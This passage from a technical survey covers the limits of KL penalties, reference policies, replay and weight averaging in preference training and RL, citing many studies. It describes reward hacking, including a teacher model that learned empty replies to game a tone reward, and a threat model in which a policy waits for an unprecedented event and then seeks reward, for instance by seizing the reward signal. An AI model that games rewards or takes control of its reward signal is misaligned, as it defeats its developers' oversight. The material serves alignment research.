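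In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how strong this anchor should be. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs, using each model's own starting version as its reference. One model was based on Mistral and the other, from the Tulu 2 project, on Llama 2. The table gives their length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

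| β | Mistral model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

Two well-known open recipes from 2023, Zephyr and Tulu 2, had used a penalty strength of 0.1. The best values here were five to ten times smaller, but halving them again damaged both models. One reason is that the penalty applies to whole responses, which allows extreme changes to a few tokens. With weak penalties, the probability of some tokens fell by a factor of about 22,000 on average. Among common tokens, the marker that ends a response lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers.

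Removing the reference lowered the Mistral model's best score to 12.8 and made its answers twice as long as with DPO, so the anchor helped even on a test of the trained behaviour. Liu and colleagues chose the best β using the same benchmark on which they report its results, and they did not measure lost knowledge or over-refusal, so a different β could be best for limiting side effects.

β has also been hard to set in reinforcement learning. Some developers adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, reported that a constant penalty had almost no effect once the model found a very rewarding strategy, while a penalty strong enough to stop that strategy also kept the model from learning anything. They switched to a fixed KL budget that the network's design made impossible to exceed.

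### Stronger and moving references

If the trained model inherits the reference's faults, a better reference should help. Liu and colleagues replaced each model's own starting version as the reference with one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.6 on the same benchmark) or Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4).

| Trained model | Own starting version | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
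|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral model | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 model | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family. The Tulu 2 model ended below its original score of 8.5 when Mistral-Instruct was its reference. With a suitable reference, the best β was 1, at least 50 times higher than before, which makes sense if such a reference has more worth keeping. The Mistral model's score of 20.3 is almost exactly that of its reference, so it may have learned mainly to imitate a better model. Four combinations are too few to establish that the shared family explains the better results.

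Even a strong reference ranks many pairs incorrectly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found on the same preference data that a Llama-3-8B model that had already gone through preference training still gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs.

In such pairs, the handicap makes DPO stop too early. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). Suppose β is 1, the reference favours the rejected response by 3 in log-probability, and training has reduced this gap to 1. The model still assigns the worse response nearly three times the probability of the better one, but the σ factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 because the model has already improved on its reference by 2.

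Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. In the example, the factor becomes 0.73, and training continues to make large updates until the ranking is right. With everything else equal, a Llama-3-8B model ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. But the reference is sometimes right when the label is wrong, and HyPO then removes a useful limit on how strongly the model learns from the wrong label.

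They also compared methods that treat the reference differently. TR-DPO updates it during training, and SimPO does not use one. The version of HyPO tested here also uses a reference that had already gone through preference training, and it requires the preferred response to win by an additional margin. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, which are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' because the training differed.

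| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO, moving reference | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO, no reference | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

The moving reference beat the fixed one in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. Using no reference also beat the fixed one in all four, and it beat the moving reference on both Mistral models. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that dropping the reference hurt performance. But they removed the reference without replacing it, while SimPO, which also has no reference, adds other safeguards, such as dividing log-probabilities by response length.

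About half of HyPO's advantage over DPO on the Llama 3 base model came from the better reference. With an ordinary reference, HyPO scored 29.3. The comparison is not quite fair, because the better reference has already been trained on preferences, which gives HyPO more preference training in total than DPO.

These scores measure how well a model follows instructions, which is what the training was for. Yuan and colleagues also tested knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, and report that HyPO matched or beat both DPO and SimPO, but they did not include TR-DPO in those tests. Whether a moving reference lets more unrelated behaviour drift is still an open question, because instruction-following scores don't measure that drift.

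For DPO-type methods, their 2026 search tried only two penalty strengths, 0.01 and 0.1. That range includes the value in the 2023 recipes and the best value Liu and colleagues found for the Mistral model.

### References with gaps

Reference C in the three-response example had a gap where the good response should have been. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue that developers create such gaps when they distil a model before preference training. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model tends to lose rare behaviour. If it then serves as both starting point and reference, it seldom produces the lost behaviour, and the penalty makes it harder for training to restore that behaviour.

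They demonstrate this with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, a broad model covers six of them, and a distilled model covers three or four. The reward is highest at one chosen cluster. Before any training on the reward, the broad model produced more than twice as many points in the high-reward region as the three-cluster model. Over 20 runs per setting, training the broad model on the reward and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. More training did not make up for distilling first. The pattern was the same with DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms.

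When DPO training starts from the reference policy, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref, so the factor σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) is one half for every pair. This includes pairs whose preferred response has almost no probability under the reference, for which Cha and Cho argue that updates vanish. Their argument needs a qualification, because the updates shrink only after the model has moved away from the reference. Yuan and colleagues describe the same early stopping.

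The evidence from language models is weaker. Cha and Cho compared a 360-million-parameter model with a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it, and training first and distilling afterwards again gave higher rewards. The larger model has more capacity as well as broader coverage, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Their target was also text to which a third model assigned high probability, and they had trained that model to concentrate on common sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a gap blocks rare behaviour.

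Reversing the KL divergence would remove the strict barrier. With reference C and the same rewards and β, the optimum under a penalty on KL(reference‖trained) gives the good response 50% probability. Cha and Cho note that developers rarely use this direction at large scale because it is unstable. Reversing the divergence would also not help a model discover a response it never samples.

### Several references at once

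A developer with several good models might want to anchor to all of them. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive what happens. If the objective contains a weighted sum of the usual penalties, one for each reference, the optimum is the same as with a single combined reference,

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

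where the weights α_i add up to 1. This is a geometric mean, so a response that any one model never gives has probability zero in the combination. With the references on the left in the KL divergence, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average, which includes every response that at least one of them gives.

The difference is large for responses that one model rarely gives. Suppose one model gives a good response 60% of the time and another gives it 0.1% of the time, and each divides the rest equally between two other responses. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 30%, while the geometric mean, after rescaling, is less than 4%. A sum of standard penalties would therefore be much better for excluding anything that one trusted model avoids than for combining the models' different skills. Aminian and colleagues prove results about how much preference data each version needs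 but do not train any language models, so the practical value of either combination is still unknown.

### Staying close to a predictive model

The reference in the cases so far lacked good behaviour, but a reference can also contain too much bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider a developer who trusts certain people never to do some harmful thing, and who uses a model trained to predict those people as the reference. A policy that stays close to this model may still be far from how those people behave.

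Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a 1% probability because it cannot rule it out. The divergence KL(people‖model), which prediction training minimises, is only about 0.01. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time matches the reference and incurs no penalty, although KL(policy‖people) is infinite. Increasing the action's probability to 50% raises the penalty to only 1.61 nats, as the earlier refusal example showed.

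Their main theorem extends this to an ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data so far, and an event that has never happened.
2. Build a variant that behaves identically until the event and from then on seeks the highest reward.
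3. The data cannot distinguish the two, because the event has not yet occurred.
4. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for rewarding actions. It therefore keeps at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
5. A policy that waits for the event and then seeks reward pays at most about Δ bits of KL divergence over its whole lifetime.

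Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More data about the people helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The conclusion matters for safety if the highest rewards come from bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues assume this but do not prove it.

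Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without instruction training. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher received a reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and each of its empty replies was scored as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, the reference policy also predicts more of them.

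Ten nats of KL divergence are enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real transcripts would show a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

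The experiment also shows why a per-token average can mislead. Lengthening the transcripts while keeping the total budget fixed left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token fell. A budget of 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer is only 0.01 nats per token, which looks very strict.

Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiment does not confirm their theorem. The theorem requires a strategy that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for another reason. One could also object that no real model is an ideal predictor and that a silent teacher is hardly a catastrophe. The experiment does support the more modest point that training can find and amplify simple behaviour to which the reference policy assigns low probability and which the humans it imitates would almost never show. Supervised fine-tuning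 before this stage might make such behaviour rarer, but they did not test that.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which keeps all the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the reference puts it at 0%. These minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the model asks a human for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the hypotheses, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, and one that is too cautious could leave the model almost no permitted actions.

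Replacing KL with another measure of distance would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues also analyse a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability. Under that limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfect.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The formula for π* requires Z to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when it isn't. The paper treats the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values decays more slowly than any exponential function. If the reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's responses, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

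Suppose the policy copies the reference except that, with probability 10/t for some large t, it gives a response with a reward above t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference, in nats, when the share of such responses in the reference is t⁻³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Threshold t | Share of policy's responses | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
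|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With a heavy tail, the model can earn enormous rewards while barely diverging from the reference. If those rewards come from errors, the model is no more useful than the reference, since it behaves like the reference nearly all the time. This is not possible with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence makes the model ever more useful.

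They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Scores on random tokens were less clear. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models could differ.

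Kwa and colleagues also give reasons their theorem may matter less in practice. The harmful policies exist, but training may not find them, since many other policies also score well. A developer can rule them out by bounding the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. With β = 0.5, a one-in-a-million response stays below eight in a million. With β = 0.05, the limit is a factor of nearly 500 million, which gives no protection. Bounding can also distort the goal, for example in stock trading, where a model should take rare large losses into account.

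Light-tailed reward errors do not make the KL penalty sufficient either. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality fell as models were optimized for a learned reward and moved further from the reference. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness are not independent, because the features that earn a response undeserved reward may also make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

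Disagreement among users is another source of error, since a single reward model represents them all. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve within a given KL limit with what RLHF achieves within the same limit. Without a limit, the worst-case ratio grows at most with the square of a parameter that describes how reliably people choose the response they value more. With a limit, it can grow exponentially for both RLHF and DPO. An alternative method avoids this growth by looking for a policy that no other policy within the limit can beat in head-to-head votes. These are worst cases in a mathematical model, so developers cannot use them to estimate how much satisfaction is lost with a typical reference policy.

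## Replaying earlier training data

With replay, the model keeps learning to predict text from an earlier training stage while it learns the new behaviour. This can protect abilities that the RLHF prompts never exercise, which the KL penalty does little to preserve.

### How replay works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of new data and compute the gradient of the safety loss, g_f.
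2. Draw a batch of old data, usually at random, and compute the gradient of the model's cross-entropy on it, g_r.
3. Move the parameters a short way against g_f + γ·g_r, where γ is the replay weight.
4. Repeat with fresh batches.

To first order, one step changes the loss on the old data by

$$-\eta\left(g_r\cdot g_f+\gamma\,\|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The dot product is negative when safety training harms the old data. The second term is never negative, so it counteracts the harm and cancels it when the two terms are equal in magnitude. If the model already predicts the old data as well as it can, g_r is close to zero, so replay can't counteract the harm until some has occurred. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* objects that replay leaves the conflicting part of the safety gradient in place, whereas projection removes it. Replay also adds computation and a mixing ratio to tune.

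Replay pulls the model towards the replayed data, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference policy. Suppose 60% of the web pages that discuss a question repeat a popular misconception, and supervised fine-tuning has taught the model to answer correctly 90% of the time. A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model pulls it towards 90% accuracy. If the model treats the question the same way when predicting documents as when answering it directly, replaying those web pages pulls it towards 40% accuracy, and replaying a reliable textbook pulls it towards 100%.

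*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) measured this difference by using the same 500 stored examples in both ways. The experiment reverses the usual roles, with the model learning ordinary tasks such as writing code while the anchor protects its safety. The examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The original model already responded appropriately to all of these requests.

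Training Mistral-7B on the stored answers cut its compliance with harmful test requests by 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful by 53.4 points. When it instead learned to match the original model's raw output scores on the same examples, a method closely related to a KL penalty, the two changes were only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Replay moved the model far from its original behaviour, even though the examples only showed what it already did.

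### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

The best-known use of replay in safety training is InstructGPT, from 2022. For every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added eight passages drawn at random from GPT-3's training data, about two million in all, and weighted the gradient from these passages by 27.8. Adding the passages doubled the training time.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. HellaSwag tests common sense, SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and the last row tests translation. Both RLHF models were trained with a KL penalty.

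| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without replay | RLHF with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Without worked examples in the prompt, replay recovered less of the loss. SQuAD fell from 64.3 to 43.7 without replay and to 59.9 with it, while DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 without replay and to 15.2 with it. A model trained only to imitate the contractors' examples scored 15.8 on DROP, so much of that loss may come from supervised fine-tuning. The comparison understates how much replay OpenAI used, because both RLHF models started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning already included 10% pretraining data.

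Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could substitute for replay. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a replay weight of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and a well-chosen value reduced the reward only slightly. Raising the KL weight to 2.0, a hundred times the default, cut the reward sharply without reversing the losses. The reference in this test was GPT-3 itself, which still had the lost abilities, so a poor reference can't explain the failure.

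The inputs are the more likely cause. In a sample of customer prompts from the same project, only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, which is the task in SQuAD and DROP. However, the comparison changed both the inputs and the type of loss. Ouyang and colleagues don't report results for a KL penalty measured on pretraining text, which would have separated the two effects.

The KL penalty was still necessary with replay. Human ratings were poor when the KL weight was 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Replay also did not stop the decline completely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

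Replaying earlier training data can also bring back a model's earlier faults. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 31% of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers as true. RLHF without replay raised this to 55%, but with replay it was 30%. The judge overstated the gains from RLHF, but human raters also found the small model with replay slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. At 175 billion parameters, the drop was much smaller, from 76% true answers without replay to 71% with it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that replay may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contain it, and suggest filtering out toxic text first.

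OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public summary of the work, says that replay roughly maintained performance on safety and human preferences. That seems fair for the large model but less so for the small model's truthfulness.

### Averaging the weights instead

A developer without access to the pretraining data can't replay it, but can still keep the model's original weights. Model averaging combines these with the weights after RLHF:

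$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. The method needs no anchor data or further training, so a developer can try many values of α with little compute.

One reason to expect a good trade-off is that small moves away from the original model do disproportionately little damage. Suppose the reward follows a parabola that peaks at the trained model, and the damage grows with the square of the distance from the original. The halfway point has 75% of the gain in reward and 25% of the damage. Real losses aren't this simple, and the same argument applies to any method that shortens the move, including stopping early.

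*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging with many other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. In the main experiments, the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt and was then trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common sense first improved and then declined.

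Averaging the two models gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping and penalties on weight changes. It also beat KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Lin and colleagues think this is because the two models rely on partly different internal features, and the average can draw on both sets. They expect averaging to help most in layers where the old and new tasks need similar features. Consistent with this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the other abilities.

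The researchers tested replay by mixing in pretraining data, in amounts ranging from a quarter to four times the amount of RLHF data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension, but did worse than averaging on commonsense questions and translation, even with the most replay data. They suspect that a random sample under-represents some abilities. The largest sample had 400 million tokens, about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining set. A skill that accounts for one token in a million would get about 400 tokens in that sample.

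This is plausible, but a larger random sample would solve only part of the problem. It would contain more varied examples of the rare skill, but their share of the replay loss would stay at one in a million. To protect the skill more strongly, the developer would have to sample it more often than it occurs in the pretraining data, which requires knowing in advance that it is at risk. Random sampling also worked fairly well for translation in InstructGPT, although that model was far larger and trained differently.

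The experiment measured alignment by a reward score and did not test over-refusal. Averaging partly reverses every change that training made, so it could weaken a model's refusals on the few dangerous topics where they need to be firm.

### Protecting what the model learns along the way

Pretraining replay and model averaging both preserve abilities the model had before the current stage. But a model can also learn something during reinforcement learning and lose it before training ends. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematics, logic puzzles and coding. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update. The problems the model learns from therefore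 keep changing, even though the dataset stays the same.

To test whether this shifting order causes forgetting, they collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, in their original order for one copy of the model and shuffled for another. For each problem, they measured how far the model's final success rate fell below its earlier best, then averaged the results. This loss was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, it was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

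The replay method stores correct answers as the model produces them. Each training step adds the cross-entropy on a sample of these answers to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. The sampling favours problems the model has recently found hard, but temporarily makes problems that were just replayed less likely to be chosen.

The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved in one try and in at least one of 64 tries. The second measure shows whether the model can still produce a solution.

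| Model and task | Tries | Before training | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 1 | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| | 64 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 1 | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| | 64 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 1 | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| | 64 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

In mathematics, the larger Qwen model gained 28.2 points without replay, then lost 17.5 of them by the end of training. With replay, it gained 22.1 points and lost only 4.5. The effect was largest on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, where a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31.8% without replay and 58.6% with it. Without replay, the model stopped producing correct answers to problems it had previously solved, so training had none left to reinforce.

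Shen and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence from the original model, with weights of 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both penalties limited what the model learned, and it still forgot more than with replay. Neither penalty matched replay, whether the model had one try or 64.

A fixed reference can't protect such gains because it predates them. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, training raises this to 80%, and later updates lower it to 20%. If nothing else about the answers changes, KL(trained‖reference) falls from 1.91 to 0.14 nats as the model forgets, so the penalty rewards forgetting. With replay, if the probability of a stored correct answer falls by the same factor of four, the loss on that answer rises by ln 4, about 1.39, and the next updates push the probability back up. Replacing the reference during training would let the penalty protect some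 later gains.

The KL penalty did better in coding, where the original models could already solve 81% to 86% of the problems within 64 tries. The reference therefore contained most of the solutions worth protecting. The stronger penalty preserved most of this coverage, but the model improved much less than with replay.

None of these experiments involve safety training, and the method depends on a program that can check whether an answer is correct. A developer could store good refusals and good answers to harmless requests in the same way, but if the judge accepts unnecessary refusals, replaying the stored data would preserve those too.

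### How much old data is enough

Recent measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning needs very little replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as legal documents and code. They found that making 1% of the mix pretraining data largely prevented forgetting, with little effect on the new task. They measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pretraining text, which closely followed

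$$\text{forgetting}\;\approx\;A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text, and this α and β are unrelated to the earlier ones. Replay enters the formula as if it made the model larger by a factor of 1 + Bp.

For code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61. With these values, 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 16 times larger, and reduces the first term by 82%. Raising replay to 5% increases the reduction only to 93%. For Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining data, 1% replay only halves the term. The constant E, about 0.05, remains however much old data the developer adds.

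This rule of thumb does not carry over to RLHF. InstructGPT was trained on eight passages of pretraining text per response. When Ouyang and colleagues used four at the same replay weight, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. Reinforcement learning produces different gradients from next-token training, and the models were also different, so the gap has several possible causes. The average loss on pretraining text could also stay low while the model forgets a rare skill, which Lin and colleagues suspect happened in their experiments.

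Replay can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models with only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of general web text mixed in, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. The gain was smallest for code, which also tolerated the least replay. Replay helped most when the pretraining data had contained little of the new material.

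They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, they replayed similar public datasets instead. Replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. This is relevant to safety training because most developers who fine-tune an open model also lack access to its pretraining data. But neither this study nor Bethune and colleagues' tested refusals or unlearning, so it remains unknown whether replay would make safety training itself more efficient.

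Researchers have studied which examples to replay less than how many to replay. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies this choice for safety examples mixed into ordinary fine-tuning, the same reversed setting that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. It finds that refusal examples from a wide range of harm categories preserve safety with less added data than a random selection. Choosing examples for refusal alone is risky, since over-refusal rose by more than 50 points in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results even though 30% of their stored examples were helpful answers to harmless requests.

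## The model's own outputs as an anchor

Replay protects old behaviour by adding old text to the training data. A developer can also limit side effects without extra data by having the model itself write the new answers, because training then has less to change.

This happens because cross-entropy training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives low probability. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a token at 95% gets a push of 0.05 and a token at 2% gets 0.98. The model's own answers consist mostly of likely tokens. Another author's answers contain many unlikely ones, a lot of which reflect the author's vocabulary, layout or length rather than the new task. Training on those answers teaches the model the author's style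 along with the task, and it does so by changing parameters that other behaviour also depends on.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are short and correct, 10% are long and correct, and the rest are wrong. If the developer samples answers from the model and trains it on the correct ones, it moves towards giving 75% short and 25% long answers. If the developer trains it on a teacher's correct answers, which are all long, it moves towards giving only long ones. Both models end up always correct, but KL(trained‖original) is 0.92 nats for the model trained on its own answers and 2.30 for the one trained on the teacher's, and the extra 1.39 nats come only from the difference in style.

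Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the general rule. If the original model is correct with probability P, any model that is always correct satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{original})=-\ln P+\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{original given a correct answer})$$

The last term is zero only if the trained model gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the original. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest provably converges to the always-correct model closest to the original, even without a KL penalty. Neural networks do not fully meet those conditions.

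### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. On each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it learns. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO is an algorithm that favours answers scoring above the average for the same prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

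To compare the methods at equal performance on the new task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept the best trade-offs for each method. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and a coding test, and for the robot on opening and closing drawers. These scores hardly changed as the model got better at the new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised training, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. Supervised training on chemistry had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

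Shenfeld and colleagues then found that KL(original‖trained), measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets. In a toy experiment, a small network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and they measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. R², the share of variation that a fitted curve explains, was 0.96 in this experiment and 0.71 for the language models. The other direction of KL did almost as well in the toy experiment, at 0.93, while changes in weights or activations reached at most 0.58.

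In the toy task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task in many ways. For each image, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's predictions by removing the wrong digits and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Supervised training on labels from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one, caused more. The protection therefore seems to come from the distribution the model learns, regardless of the training algorithm.

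A further comparison, on the chemistry task, ruled out the possibility that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because, unlike supervised training, it also pushes the model away from wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on another model's right and wrong answers caused about as much as supervised training.

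### Fresh samples and fixed ones

Responses are on-policy if they come from the model in its current state. Answers sampled once, before training, are on-policy only at the start. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training Llama and Qwen models on following instructions, on MMLU questions and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows how many percentage points two small models lost on average on the other tests. Negative numbers are gains.

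| Model and new task | Answers from a 70B model | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

In half the cases, the model forgot more when it trained on its own correct answers than on the larger model's. This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, because keeping a model's correct samples is how one would draw from the ideal distribution in the toy experiment. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on them twice. Cross-entropy training pushes the probability of those answers towards 1, so the model can move far from the distribution they came from. A lower learning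 rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

Sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass over the data prevented most of the forgetting. On instruction following and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task and forgot little or nothing. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which samples at every step. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty does not explain why GRPO causes so little forgetting.

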